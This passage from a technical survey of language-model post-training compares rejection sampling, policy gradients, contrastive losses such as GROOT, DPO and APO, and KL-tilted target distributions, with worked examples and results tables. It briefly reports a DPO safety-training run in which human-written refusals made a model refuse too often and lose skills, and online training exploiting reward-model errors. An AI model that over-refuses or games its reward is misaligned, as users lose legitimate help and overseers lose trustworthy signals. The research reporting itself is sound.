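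| RAFT | The best of several samples per prompt | The improved model, for every batch |
| One-round rejection sampling | Every accepted sample | The base model only |

Filtering gives each sample a weight of 0 or 1, so all of these methods are forms of reward weighting. Resampling matters most when rewards are graded, because repeated rounds amplify small differences in reward. If two equally probable outputs have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, one exact round of reward weighting makes the first 1.1 times as probable as the second. Ten rounds make it 2.9 times as probable, and fifty rounds make it 194 times as probable.

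### Where filtering leads

With a 0/1 reward, exact filtering finishes in one round. In the five-output example, 1,000 samples from the base model include about 100 of y₁, 220 of y₂ and 180 of y₃, and the checker rejects the other 500. Maximum likelihood training on the 500 accepted samples gives each output a probability equal to its share of them, which is 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for the correct outputs and zero for the wrong ones. A second round of sampling and filtering changes nothing, because the checker accepts every sample.

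These are the probabilities of the filtered model, so likelihood training here minimises the forward KL to that model. The gradient of this KL is −Σ filtered(y) · ∇log π(y), and the filtered model's probability for y is base(y) · R(y) / Z, where Z is the base model's success rate, here 0.5. The gradient is therefore

−(1/Z) · E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from the base model

and apart from the factor 1/Z, this is the ordinary likelihood gradient on the accepted samples. Kruszewski and colleagues give this derivation, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, interpret STaR and RAFT in the same way.

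The result assumes unlimited samples. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that a model can overfit a fixed pool. In the example, if only four samples pass the checker, there is a 41% chance that y₁ isn't among them. An exact fit to those four would then give y₁ probability zero, so no later round would sample it.

Forward KL also does nothing to keep a model's probability on outputs missing from the data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that mixes an old behaviour, with weight w, and a new one. If the two don't overlap, training only on new examples adds log(1/(1 − w)) to the loss, which is smallest at w = 0, so the old behaviour disappears. Making old examples a fraction λ of the data keeps it at weight λ. Forgetting is milder when a model trains on its own accepted samples, because they come from things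 it already does, but this doesn't protect skills that the training prompts never exercise.

### The same first step as REINFORCE

When the samples come from the current model and the rewards are still 0 or 1, REINFORCE without a baseline gives correct samples a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. Its gradient is therefore again the likelihood gradient on the correct samples, up to scale.

At the start of training, the current model is the base model, so both equivalences hold. In the five-output example, the likelihood gradient on filtered samples is 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, −0.25 and −0.25 for the five logits, exactly twice the policy gradient. As training continues, likelihood training on the fixed dataset converges to a model in which y₂ is 2.2 times as probable as y₁, the same ratio as in the base model. But two policy-gradient steps raise that ratio to about 2.5, and nothing in the objective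 lowers it again.

The factor of two is one over the success rate, and it matters once there are many prompts. Averaging over each prompt's accepted samples instead of adding them up multiplies that prompt's gradient by roughly one over its success rate. The logarithmic objective that Tajwar and colleagues prefer to expected reward weights prompts in the same way.

### Results against policy gradients

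Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems. They tuned each method separately and drew four samples per prompt for RAFT and GRPO. Their RAFT++ adds PPO's ratio and clipping to RAFT. The figures are average accuracies over three tests, in per cent.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
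| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ performs almost as well as GRPO, but this is weak evidence for plain imitation, because RAFT++ is close to a policy gradient with a 0/1 reward and no baseline. Plain RAFT is a fairer test. Despite its simplicity, it achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model.

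RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of RAFT++, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability across possible outputs, had fallen sharply. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 on the Llama model kept entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training.

The deficit was larger in some other experiments. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested rejection sampling with fresh samples in every round. With a 7-billion-parameter model, rejection sampling averaged 48.3% across six mathematics tests, against 49.5% for GRPO and 51.2% for DAPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it averaged 52.8%, against 59.9% for DAPO. Imitation may fall further behind as models grow, but only the smaller model had specialised training in mathematics, so the larger gap may not be due to size.

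### Easy prompts and unsolved prompts

Filtering fills the dataset with easy problems. With 20 samples each, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 18 accepted outputs, and one it solves 5% of the time contributes about one. The effect on training is less lopsided than these counts, because making 18 correct outputs more probable mostly moves probability from one correct output to another. If a single logit controls whether the model succeeds, the average gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That is 0.09 for the easy prompt and 0.048 for the hard one, a ratio of about 2 instead of 18, so most of the easy prompt's extra outputs only add noise and waste computation.

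One can cap the number of accepted outputs per prompt, or give hard prompts more weight. Chen and colleagues tried weights of 1 − p and √((1 − p)/p). The two did about equally well, and both beat equal weights.

A prompt with no accepted output is a harder problem because it contributes nothing to training. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one success. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticises the usual sampling step as too coarse for this reason. STaR's remedy takes less compute. It shows the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. This works for a problem with a short known answer, but not for an unproved theorem, where the proof itself is the answer.

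GRPO ignores unsolved prompts too, and Xiong and colleagues found that this helps. Their REINFORCE runs gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so training on a prompt with only wrong answers made all of them less likely. Removing these prompts improved the training reward far more than removing prompts with only right answers. Removing both kinds gave 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the Llama model, level with GRPO, and also dividing by the standard deviation added little. Imitation is therefore no worse than GRPO on unsolved prompts, though neither method learns to solve them.

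### Putting the wrong samples back

Filtering also discards failures on prompts the model sometimes solves. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether this matters. Some researchers prefer to update only on good outputs, while others find that lowering the probability of bad ones raises that of good ones faster.

With on-policy samples, rewarding right outputs with 1 gives the same expected gradient as penalising wrong ones with −1, because the two rewards differ only by a baseline. The gradients from individual samples differ, however. Rewarding one correct output lowers the logits of the other correct ones, as the single-sample estimate for y₁ did. In the same example, penalising a sampled y₄ raises the logits of all three correct outputs, by 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and that of the other wrong output by 0.25. With only a few samples per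 prompt, training on right samples therefore favours whichever correct answers happened to be sampled.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight samples per problem. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in per cent.

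| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right samples at weight 0.1, wrong at −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, adding the wrong samples back raised pass@1 by 2.5 points and pass@256 by 5.5, and even training on wrong samples alone did nearly as well. The AIME results are less clear, because training on right samples alone had the best pass@1 and the 13-point gap at pass@256 amounts to only four of the 30 problems.

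Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that using both right and wrong samples worked best on all of them. With right samples only, one model's reward dropped sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without reasoning. They also scaled the advantages of right and wrong samples separately, by factors from 0.2 to 5, and got the best validation results when right samples had half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues used a much lower ratio, 0.1, so the best ratio probably has to be found by trial for each set-up.

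A negative weight brings back the instability that filtering avoids, but at least two methods can control it. Le Roux and colleagues multiply each wrong output's weight by the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability when sampled, with the ratio capped at 1. The penalty then shrinks as the output becomes less likely, while right outputs keep their full weight. With several rounds of this training and some data curation, 8-billion-parameter models performed as well as a 70-billion-parameter model.

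Chen and colleagues stay within likelihood training. Their method, Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), treats the old model as a mixture of its right and wrong outputs:

old = p · right + (1 − p) · wrong

Rearranging gives wrong = (old − p · right) / (1 − p). NFT replaces "right" with the model being trained and maximises the likelihood that this formula gives to the wrong samples. In the five-output example, the formula initially gives y₄ a probability of (0.25 − 0.5 · 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.25. As the model's own probability for y₄ falls to zero, this rises to its maximum of 0.5, so pushing y₄ down further gains nothing.

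Adding the wrong samples in this way raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.3% to 51.7%, slightly above DAPO's. It raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 52.8% to 59.2%, slightly below DAPO's. Training on right samples alone produced about 80% of the larger model's total gain. Harsher penalties on wrong answers lowered the scores. NFT with the weights √((1 − p)/p) has exactly the same gradient as GRPO when every update uses fresh samples. Most of the difference between imitation and policy gradients in these experiments therefore comes from the wrong samples, which likelihood training can also use.

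Graded rewards have no natural line between right and wrong, so using them requires choosing a threshold. For open-ended questions, *EAPO* (2026) sets the threshold at the mean reward and gives samples above and below it separate weights.

Wrong answers can also be useful outside the generator's own loss. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) adds a second copy of the model, trained on wrong answers, to one trained on right answers. Going from 64 to 128 wrong examples added nearly 15% to accuracy, while doubling the right examples added less than 1% on average. Because so few examples produced the gain, they probably brought out knowledge the model already had. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that training on incorrect reasoning can improve performance outside the training domain, possibly because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound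 steps, which a filter on final answers throws away.

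## Generating, correcting and contrasting outputs

Policy gradients and imitation both rely on the model producing a good output by chance. Hashimoto and Raman instead edit one of the model's flawed outputs into a good one, then train the model to prefer the edited version.

Their method, GROOT, is for sequence labelling, where a model copies out a sentence with tags around parts of it, as in the blender query. It starts from a model already trained by maximum likelihood on human-labelled sentences. For each training sentence, beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs instead of sampling at random, finds five candidate labellings. GROOT scores them and picks the best one that still has a mistake it can fix. It then improves that candidate with a correction function, which edits a flawed output into one with a higher reward. The model trains on these pairs of original and corrected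 labellings for up to 200 steps, then generates new candidates, and the loop repeats, for nine iterations by default.

The default correction function has two operations. "Replace" corrects a wrong tag that covers the right words, and "drop" removes any tag that doesn't match the human labelling. If doing both would reproduce the human labelling exactly, the function only drops tags, so the corrected version is usually still imperfect. This is deliberate, because the aim is to show the model better outputs than its own, including ones it would rarely generate. A third operation, "annotate", adds missing tags, but the default omits it because the reward puts most weight on precision.

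### The margin loss

For a flawed output and its correction, the loss is

max(0, m − log p(corrected) + log p(flawed))

m = α · (reward of corrected − reward of flawed)

This contrastive loss makes the better of two outputs more probable relative to the worse. It reaches zero when the corrected output is e^m times as probable as the flawed one. Until then, its gradient raises the log-probability of the corrected output and lowers that of the flawed output with equal weight. The reward appears only in m, which is constant for each pair, so any black-box reward can be used. Stopping at zero also limits the penalty on the flawed output, which a plain negative weight does not do.

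Hashimoto and Raman give a small example with the six words X Y Z W U V. The human annotation labels X as A, "W U" as B and V as C. The model labels X as D, "Z W U" as E and V as F, all wrongly. Its precision, with the double penalty for wrong labels, is −2 and its recall is 0, so its reward is 4 · (−2) + 0 = −8. The replace operation corrects the labels on X and V, and the drop operation removes the label on "Z W U". The corrected version has two right labels and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1, its recall 2/3 and its reward 4.67. With α at 0.5, the margin is 0.5 · 12.67 = 6.33, and the loss stays above zero until the correction is about 560 times as probable as the original.

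Smaller mistakes get smaller margins. Dropping the colour tag in the blender query raises the reward from 0.67 to 4.67. That gives a margin of 2, so the correction has to be only about 7 times as probable as the mistake. The margin therefore gives the model information about how much each mistake lowers the reward.

The full loss has two more parts. A second margin term compares the human labelling with the corrected version, to keep the human labelling more probable. In the six-word example, the reward gap between them is 0.33, so the human labelling needs to be only 1.2 times as probable. The last part is the ordinary likelihood loss on the human labelling, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the margin terms. Training was fairly unstable without it. One likely reason is that a margin loss constrains only the ratio of two probabilities, so it can fall while both probabilities fall.

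### Contrasting the model's own outputs

The margin loss comes from *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021), which used it to train translation models on BLEURT, a neural network that predicts human ratings. Shu, Yoo and Ha used beam search, with no correction function, to find ten candidate translations, and the loss contrasted the candidates with the highest and lowest rewards.

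An older version of the loss contrasted the highest-reward candidate with the most probable one, which made training on BLEURT unstable. The most probable translation may be nearly as good as the best, and penalising it can let a third, worse translation become the most probable. Penalising the worst candidate is safer. Using only two candidates also saves memory, since the leading alternative had to compute gradients through all ten candidates.

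BLEURT scores rose on all four language pairs, by between 11% and 80%, but the translations improved less clearly. Crowd workers compared 50 of the trained model's translations from each of three language pairs with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model's coverage of the source's meaning 23% of the time and the original's 17% of the time, and preferred each model's fluency equally often. On Japanese to English, training on BLEURT cut the BLEU score from 28.8 to 20.8.

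This method can reorder only the candidates that beam search finds. In labelling tasks, likelihood training tends to produce one good candidate at the top and poor ones below it, and Hashimoto and Raman argue that comparing such candidates teaches the model little.

### Results on labelling tasks

They tested this with mT5, a multilingual text-to-text model, on slot filling (finding items such as the city and date in a travel request), semantic parsing of requests to voice assistants and restaurant searches, and two other labelling tasks. The four main datasets have between about 4,500 and 16,000 training sentences. Each figure below is the mean of five runs. A perfect labelling scores 5.

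| | Likelihood only | Shu and colleagues | GROOT | GROOT without the second margin term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ATIS**, top candidate | 4.26 | 4.04 | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| **ATIS**, average of five | 0.75 | 0.11 | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| **SNIPS**, top candidate | 4.07 | 4.06 | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| **SNIPS**, average of five | −0.02 | 0.68 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| **MTOP**, top candidate | 3.82 | 3.84 | 4.01 | 4.04 |
| **MTOP**, average of five | −0.93 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.15 |
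| **MIT-R**, top candidate | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.85 | 3.19 |
| **MIT-R**, average of five | −0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The largest gains are in the average over all five candidates. These gains matter to an application that uses several candidates, but a user who sees only the top candidate gets an improvement of 2% to 16%.

Contrasting the model's own outputs was often no better than likelihood training for the top candidate, and on ATIS it was worse. But it improved the average on three of the four datasets, and in some further tests its average was higher than GROOT's, for instance on MTOP with a reward based on the overlap between predicted and true labels (0.33 against 0.20). The evidence for corrections is therefore strong on ATIS and SNIPS and weaker elsewhere.

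Hashimoto and Raman say they aim to match the decoder distribution to the reward function. They measure this by rank correlation, which is 1 when the five candidates have the same order by probability and by reward. It rose from 0.68 to 0.80 on ATIS and from 0.71 to 0.84 on SNIPS, but only from 0.63 to 0.66 on MIT-R. Rank correlation is a weak test of matching because it ignores the sizes of the probabilities. A model that gives its candidates probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. The loss only sets minimum ratios between pairs of outputs, so it doesn't define a target distribution either.

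The last column of the table shows a variant that drops the comparison between the human labelling and the correction. Hashimoto and Raman call it "no gold", where "gold" means human reference labels, but the likelihood term, the correction function and the reward still use the human labelling. On MIT-R this variant had the highest reward, but it labelled only 45% of sentences perfectly, compared with 62% after likelihood training and 58% with the full method. Recall fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

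The GROOT model learned to leave doubtful words untagged. In a request to book a table for seven near Moorpark, a city, the likelihood-trained model's first choice tags "moorpark" as a geographic point of interest, while GROOT's first choice leaves it untagged. Both are wrong, but GROOT's output receives a reward of 4.67, compared with 0.67 for the other. Whether leaving doubtful words untagged is an improvement depends on how well the reward reflects the application.

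The method isn't very sensitive to its details. Correcting outputs only by dropping tags was quite effective, and so was starting from the worst candidate or a random one instead of the best. The top candidate improved less with a 13-billion-parameter version of mT5. Its reward rose from 4.31 to 4.36 on ATIS and from 4.14 to 4.18 on MTOP, which is within the spread between runs.

### The need for a known answer

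All three correction operations use the human labelling, which limits where GROOT applies. A proof checker, for example, can reject a proof but doesn't supply a better one. Labelling is also unusually easy to correct piece by piece. Removing a wrong tag leaves a valid and better output, whereas removing a false step from a proof usually leaves a gap. Hashimoto and Raman suggest that a model could act as the correction function, but their experiments use only hand-written rules. Later researchers still contrasted a better output with a worse one, but looked for other ways to get the better one.

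### Direct preference optimisation

Human preferences are one source of such pairs. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of margin loss, plus a likelihood term, to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The margin was fixed at 1 instead of being proportional to the reward gap. The model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model trained on human comparisons sorted them into better and worse.

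They also compared this with imitation by fine-tuning on the best of the eight summaries. According to the ranking model, the imitating model's summaries beat human-written references 65% of the time, and the contrastive model's did so 86% of the time. The ranking model had also provided the training signal, so this comparison could be misleading, but human raters also preferred the contrastive model. Shown 100 posts with four summaries each, they chose the contrastive model's 73% of the time and the imitating model's 5%. The contrastive model wrote longer summaries, but raters still scored its summaries higher at similar lengths.

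Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaces the fixed margin with a loss derived from reward training with a KL penalty. The model that maximises E[R] − β · KL(model || base) is

π*(y) = base(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(y) = β · log( π*(y) / base(y) ) + β · log Z

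Z is a sum over all possible outputs, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. DPO avoids the problem by using only differences in reward. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers output w to output l with probability σ(R(w) − R(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Both rewards contain the same log Z, so it cancels. Putting the model being trained in place of π* and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

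−log σ( β · log[ π(w)/base(w) ] − β · log[ π(l)/base(l) ] )

Training then needs only pairs of outputs and a record of which output in each pair is better. A proof checker or any other black-box reward can provide that record instead of a person.

The gradient of the DPO loss, like that of the margin loss, raises log π(w) and lowers log π(l) equally, but its weight shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero. The weight is proportional to the probability, under the current model's implied rewards, that l is preferred to w. This probability starts at 0.5 and, with β at 0.1, is still 0.35 when π(w)/π(l) has grown 560-fold. In the six-word example, GROOT's loss would stop pushing the two outputs apart at that point if they had started out equally probable. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight in DPO's gradient.

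DPO also discards the size of the reward gap, so a pair with rewards of −8 and 4.67 counts the same as one with 4.5 and 4.67. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites two later methods that use the gap, one by adding a margin based on the difference in scores and the other by adjusting β according to that difference.

### When both probabilities fall

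The DPO loss, like the margin loss, depends only on relative probabilities. Suppose the better and worse outputs both start at a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the better one to 0.05 and the worse one to 0.001. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the better output is half as probable as before. The probability the two outputs lost, about 0.15 in total, has gone to other outputs that may be worse than either.

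This happens in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites more than ten papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both outputs toward zero. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) attributes the effect to pairs that the network represents internally in similar ways. The number of edits separating two outputs didn't predict the effect in that paper's broader experiments, although earlier work had found in controlled settings that small edits could cause it. The close resemblance between corrections and their originals is therefore not necessarily a reason to avoid training on them.

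D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested a method much like GROOT on a general-purpose language model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, revised each answer while changing as little as possible. The researchers then trained Llama to prefer the revisions to its original answers and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Training with DPO raised Llama's score of 41.5% by at most 0.6 percentage points.

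Another loss worked much better on the same pairs:

−σ( β · log[ π(w)/base(w) ] ) + σ( β · log[ π(l)/base(l) ] )

This loss, called APO-zero, has a separate term for each output. Lowering the probability of the better output always increases the loss, which discourages training from lowering both probabilities together. APO-zero raised the score by up to 7.7 points. The similarity of the revisions to the originals also helped. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, APO-zero lowered the score by 1.7 points and DPO lowered it by 5. Two independently written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and a contrastive loss trains the model on all of those differences.

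The 7.7-point gain overstates the benefit because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints. The average gain was 2.9 points. On a later version of the benchmark, the best checkpoint gained 6.0 points with revisions, compared with 5.4 when GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers by Llama. Minimal revisions still look useful, but choosing between the model's own answers may achieve most of the gain without a stronger model to write corrections.

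Preferred answers that differ too much from the model's own can also cause problems. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests with DPO. Training on human-written refusals, to which the model assigned low probability, made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on refusals the model had generated under a special instruction avoided both problems.

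### Fresh pairs and old ones

DPO originally collected all its pairs before training started, but it can also generate new candidates in every iteration, as GROOT does. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this matters by varying how often the model generating the answers received the latest parameters. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one. For open-ended requests, they paired the best and worst answers according to a reward model, as Shu and colleagues had done for translations. The table gives, in per cent, accuracy on 500 competition problems and win rates on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended requests with GPT-4o as judge.

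| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| DPO, all pairs from the base model | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Fresh pairs made a large difference, but the generator didn't have to be updated at every step. In mathematics, updating it every 100 steps still gave 58.9%. With fresh pairs, DPO did about as well as GRPO, although it trained on just two answers per prompt. Using every possible pair of right and wrong answers didn't improve results substantially. Adding a likelihood term didn't help either, probably because the probabilities of the preferred answers weren't falling much in these runs.

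*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) found a similar pattern in protein structure prediction, where each score may require substantial resources. With 100 scored samples, old and fresh pairs did about equally well. With 1,000, fresh pairs reached an average structural similarity to the target of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while old pairs stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. The result comes from a single protein, though.

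Generating fresh pairs during training doesn't always work better than using a fixed set. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, DPO on a fixed set of pairs improved the model, while online DPO stayed close to the baseline. The paper attributes this to online training exploiting the errors of a separate reward model, which training on a fixed dataset uses only once. This explanation is incomplete, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model for open-ended requests and got much better results with online training. The quality of the reward model may determine whether the benefit of fresh pairs outweighs the harm from exploiting its errors.

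### Corrections from feedback

A model can also correct its own answer after reading a critique. The critique may come from a person, another model or a program, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes early methods that trained the model on the revised answer alone. Later methods kept the critique in the prompt, so that the model learned to turn a critique into a correction, but it may also learn to follow critiques that are wrong.

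Several recent methods combine such revisions with policy gradients. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) has the model draft several answers, gets a judge's feedback on each, and has the model revise each one. It then puts drafts and revisions into a single GRPO group. Suppose four drafts all score 0, so that on their own they would give no gradient. If two of the four revisions score 1, the group mean is 0.25, and the good revisions get advantages of 0.75 before any division by the standard deviation. Training can then make those answers more probable even when no feedback is in the prompt. But the model wrote the revisions with feedback in the prompt, so they aren't samples from its distribution without feedback. The gradient estimate is biased unless the probability ratio accounts for this.

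*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) credits the first answer with part of the success of later ones. In one version, the model answers once, then retries separately after an outside critique and after a critique it wrote itself. The first answer's return is its own score plus the average score of the two retries multiplied by a discount factor γ. A first answer that is wrong but easy to repair can therefore get a positive advantage. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws feedback from outside critiques and from other attempts at the same prompt, since different attempts often fail in different ways.

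Contrastive training can also use revisions of answers that were already right. To teach clearer reasoning, *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) collects several lines of reasoning that reach the correct answer, combines their key steps into a new version, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the new version to each of the originals. The final answer's score is the same for both versions in each pair, so the method depends on the rewrite being better.

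### Pairs of images

For images, a random change can take the place of a correction. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, generate two images from the same initial noise and add a little fresh randomness along the way. The two usually share a layout but differ in details. If the images are x₁ and x₂, the training signal is

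(R(x₂) − R(x₁)) · (x₂ − x₁) / (size of x₂ − x₁)²

This always points toward the image with the higher reward, because swapping the two images flips both signs. Dividing by the squared size prevents large changes from counting twice, since they also tend to produce larger reward differences. The result is a finite-difference estimate of how the reward changes along one random direction. As in GROOT, the reward difference sets the strength of the update, so a pair with equal rewards has no effect.

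Training then shifts the network's output in this direction at every denoising step of both images. This assumes that nudging a half-finished image in some direction moves the finished image in roughly the same direction. McAllister and colleagues support the assumption with theoretical arguments and cite image-editing methods that also rely on it, but acknowledge that one can construct counterexamples.

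An experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium compared the method with Flow-GRPO, the version of GRPO for flow-matching image models. The reward combined a model of human preferences with a vision-language model's assessment of whether the image matched the prompt. With 40 denoising steps per image, the method reached the same reward as Flow-GRPO 19 times faster in computing time, and it was 5 times faster than a quicker 10-step version. Part of the speedup came from inefficiencies in the Flow-GRPO software.

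Pairing images accounts for only part of the improvement. On a separate test of how well images match their prompts, Flow-GRPO's best score was 79.6. Changing only how the sampler adds randomness raised it to 82.9, and the complete method reached 84.3, so the sampler accounts for most of the gain. The finite-difference update mattered more for speed, raising the score after 200 rounds of training from 76.7 to 82.1.

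For these rewards, estimating the gradient worked at least as well as computing it. The best score was 84.3 with the estimate and 83.7 with the actual gradient, obtained by backpropagating through the reward model. The method also works when the reward comes directly from a person. One of the researchers spent about four hours comparing 3,200 pairs of images as the model generated them, and the model trained on those choices alone. The sample images improved visibly over 50 rounds, but McAllister and colleagues report no scores for this experiment.

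## Matching a chosen target distribution

Neither a contrastive loss nor expected reward specifies what probabilities the trained model should have. In the five-output example, a model that always answers y₁ has an expected reward of 1, and so does a model that spreads its answers over all three correct outputs. As Dymetman points out, infinitely many distributions reach the maximum expected reward when the reward is 0/1, and plain REINFORCE favours none of them.

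Some researchers therefore recommend choosing the target distribution before the training method. This separates the question of what an ideal model would do from the question of which faults matter more when a real model falls short. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that stating the target openly also makes developers more accountable.

### Three meanings of "matching the reward"

The simplest target gives each output a probability proportional to its reward. This suits molecule design, where a chemist wants many different candidates to test. It works badly for text. Lean, for example, ignores comments, so every valid proof has a vast number of copies padded with nonsense comments. These all get a reward of 1, so nearly all the probability would go to them.

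The tilted distribution avoids this by starting from the base model, which rarely writes such nonsense:

tilted(y) = base(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The derivation of DPO used the same distribution. Z is its normalising constant, and a smaller β tilts it more strongly toward high rewards.

The filtered model goes further and removes every output that the checker rejects, so it needs a yes-or-no reward. In the five-output example, the targets are:

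| Output | Base | Proportional to reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| y₂ | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| y₃ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| y₄ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |
| y₅ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |
| **All correct outputs** | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 |

Papers don't always make clear which target they mean, and GROOT's rank correlation doesn't settle it.

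### What a KL penalty aims at

The derivation of DPO took it as given that the tilted distribution maximises reward with a KL penalty. To see why it does, start from its logarithm, which is log base(y) + R(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the definition of reverse KL gives

KL(model || tilted) = KL(model || base) − E[R(y)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[R(y)] − β · KL(model || base) = β · log Z − β · KL(model || tilted)

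The left side is the penalised objective from policy-gradient training. On the right, β · log Z doesn't depend on the model being trained. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL to the tilted distribution. Dymetman credits this result to Korbak and colleagues (2022).

In the example at β = 1, Z is 1.86 and the constant is 0.62, which is the highest score any model can get. The base model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores 0.50. The filtered model has an expected reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.69, so it scores 0.31. At this setting, a model that is wrong half the time scores higher than one that is always right. At β = 0.1, the filtered model scores 0.93 and the base model still scores 0.50, so the order reverses.

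β is hard to choose because its effect depends on the base model's success rate. With a 0/1 reward, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so a β of 0.5 raises a success rate of 50% to 88%, but one of 1% only to 7%. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired success rate and calculating β from it. To reach 90%, β has to be 0.45 if the base model succeeds half the time and 0.23 if it succeeds 10% of the time. Reaching the same rate on every prompt in a training set with easy and hard prompts would therefore require a different β for each prompt, and an estimate of each prompt's success rate to calculate it.

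### The filtered model as a limit

Tilting multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change. As β falls toward zero, the probability of wrong outputs also approaches zero, and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model.

The filtered model is also the closest to the base model of all models that are always right. For any such model,

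KL(model || base) = KL(model || filtered) + log(1 / base success rate)

In the example, the last term is 0.69, which is the filtered model's distance from the base model. A model that always answers y₂ is at a distance of 0.82 + 0.69 = 1.51. The filtered model therefore scores higher on the penalised objective, but only by 0.82 · β, which is 0.08 at β = 0.1 and 0.008 at β = 0.01. Lowering β brings the target closer to fully correct, but also shrinks the advantage of the more varied model.

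Reverse KL can't be used to train directly toward the filtered model, though that would be simpler. A language model's softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so every wrong output keeps some probability and the reverse KL is infinite, as it was for the base model. It is infinite whether the model is wrong once in a billion answers or half the time, so there is nothing to minimise. Even the tilted distribution has an infinite reverse KL to the filtered model at every β above zero.

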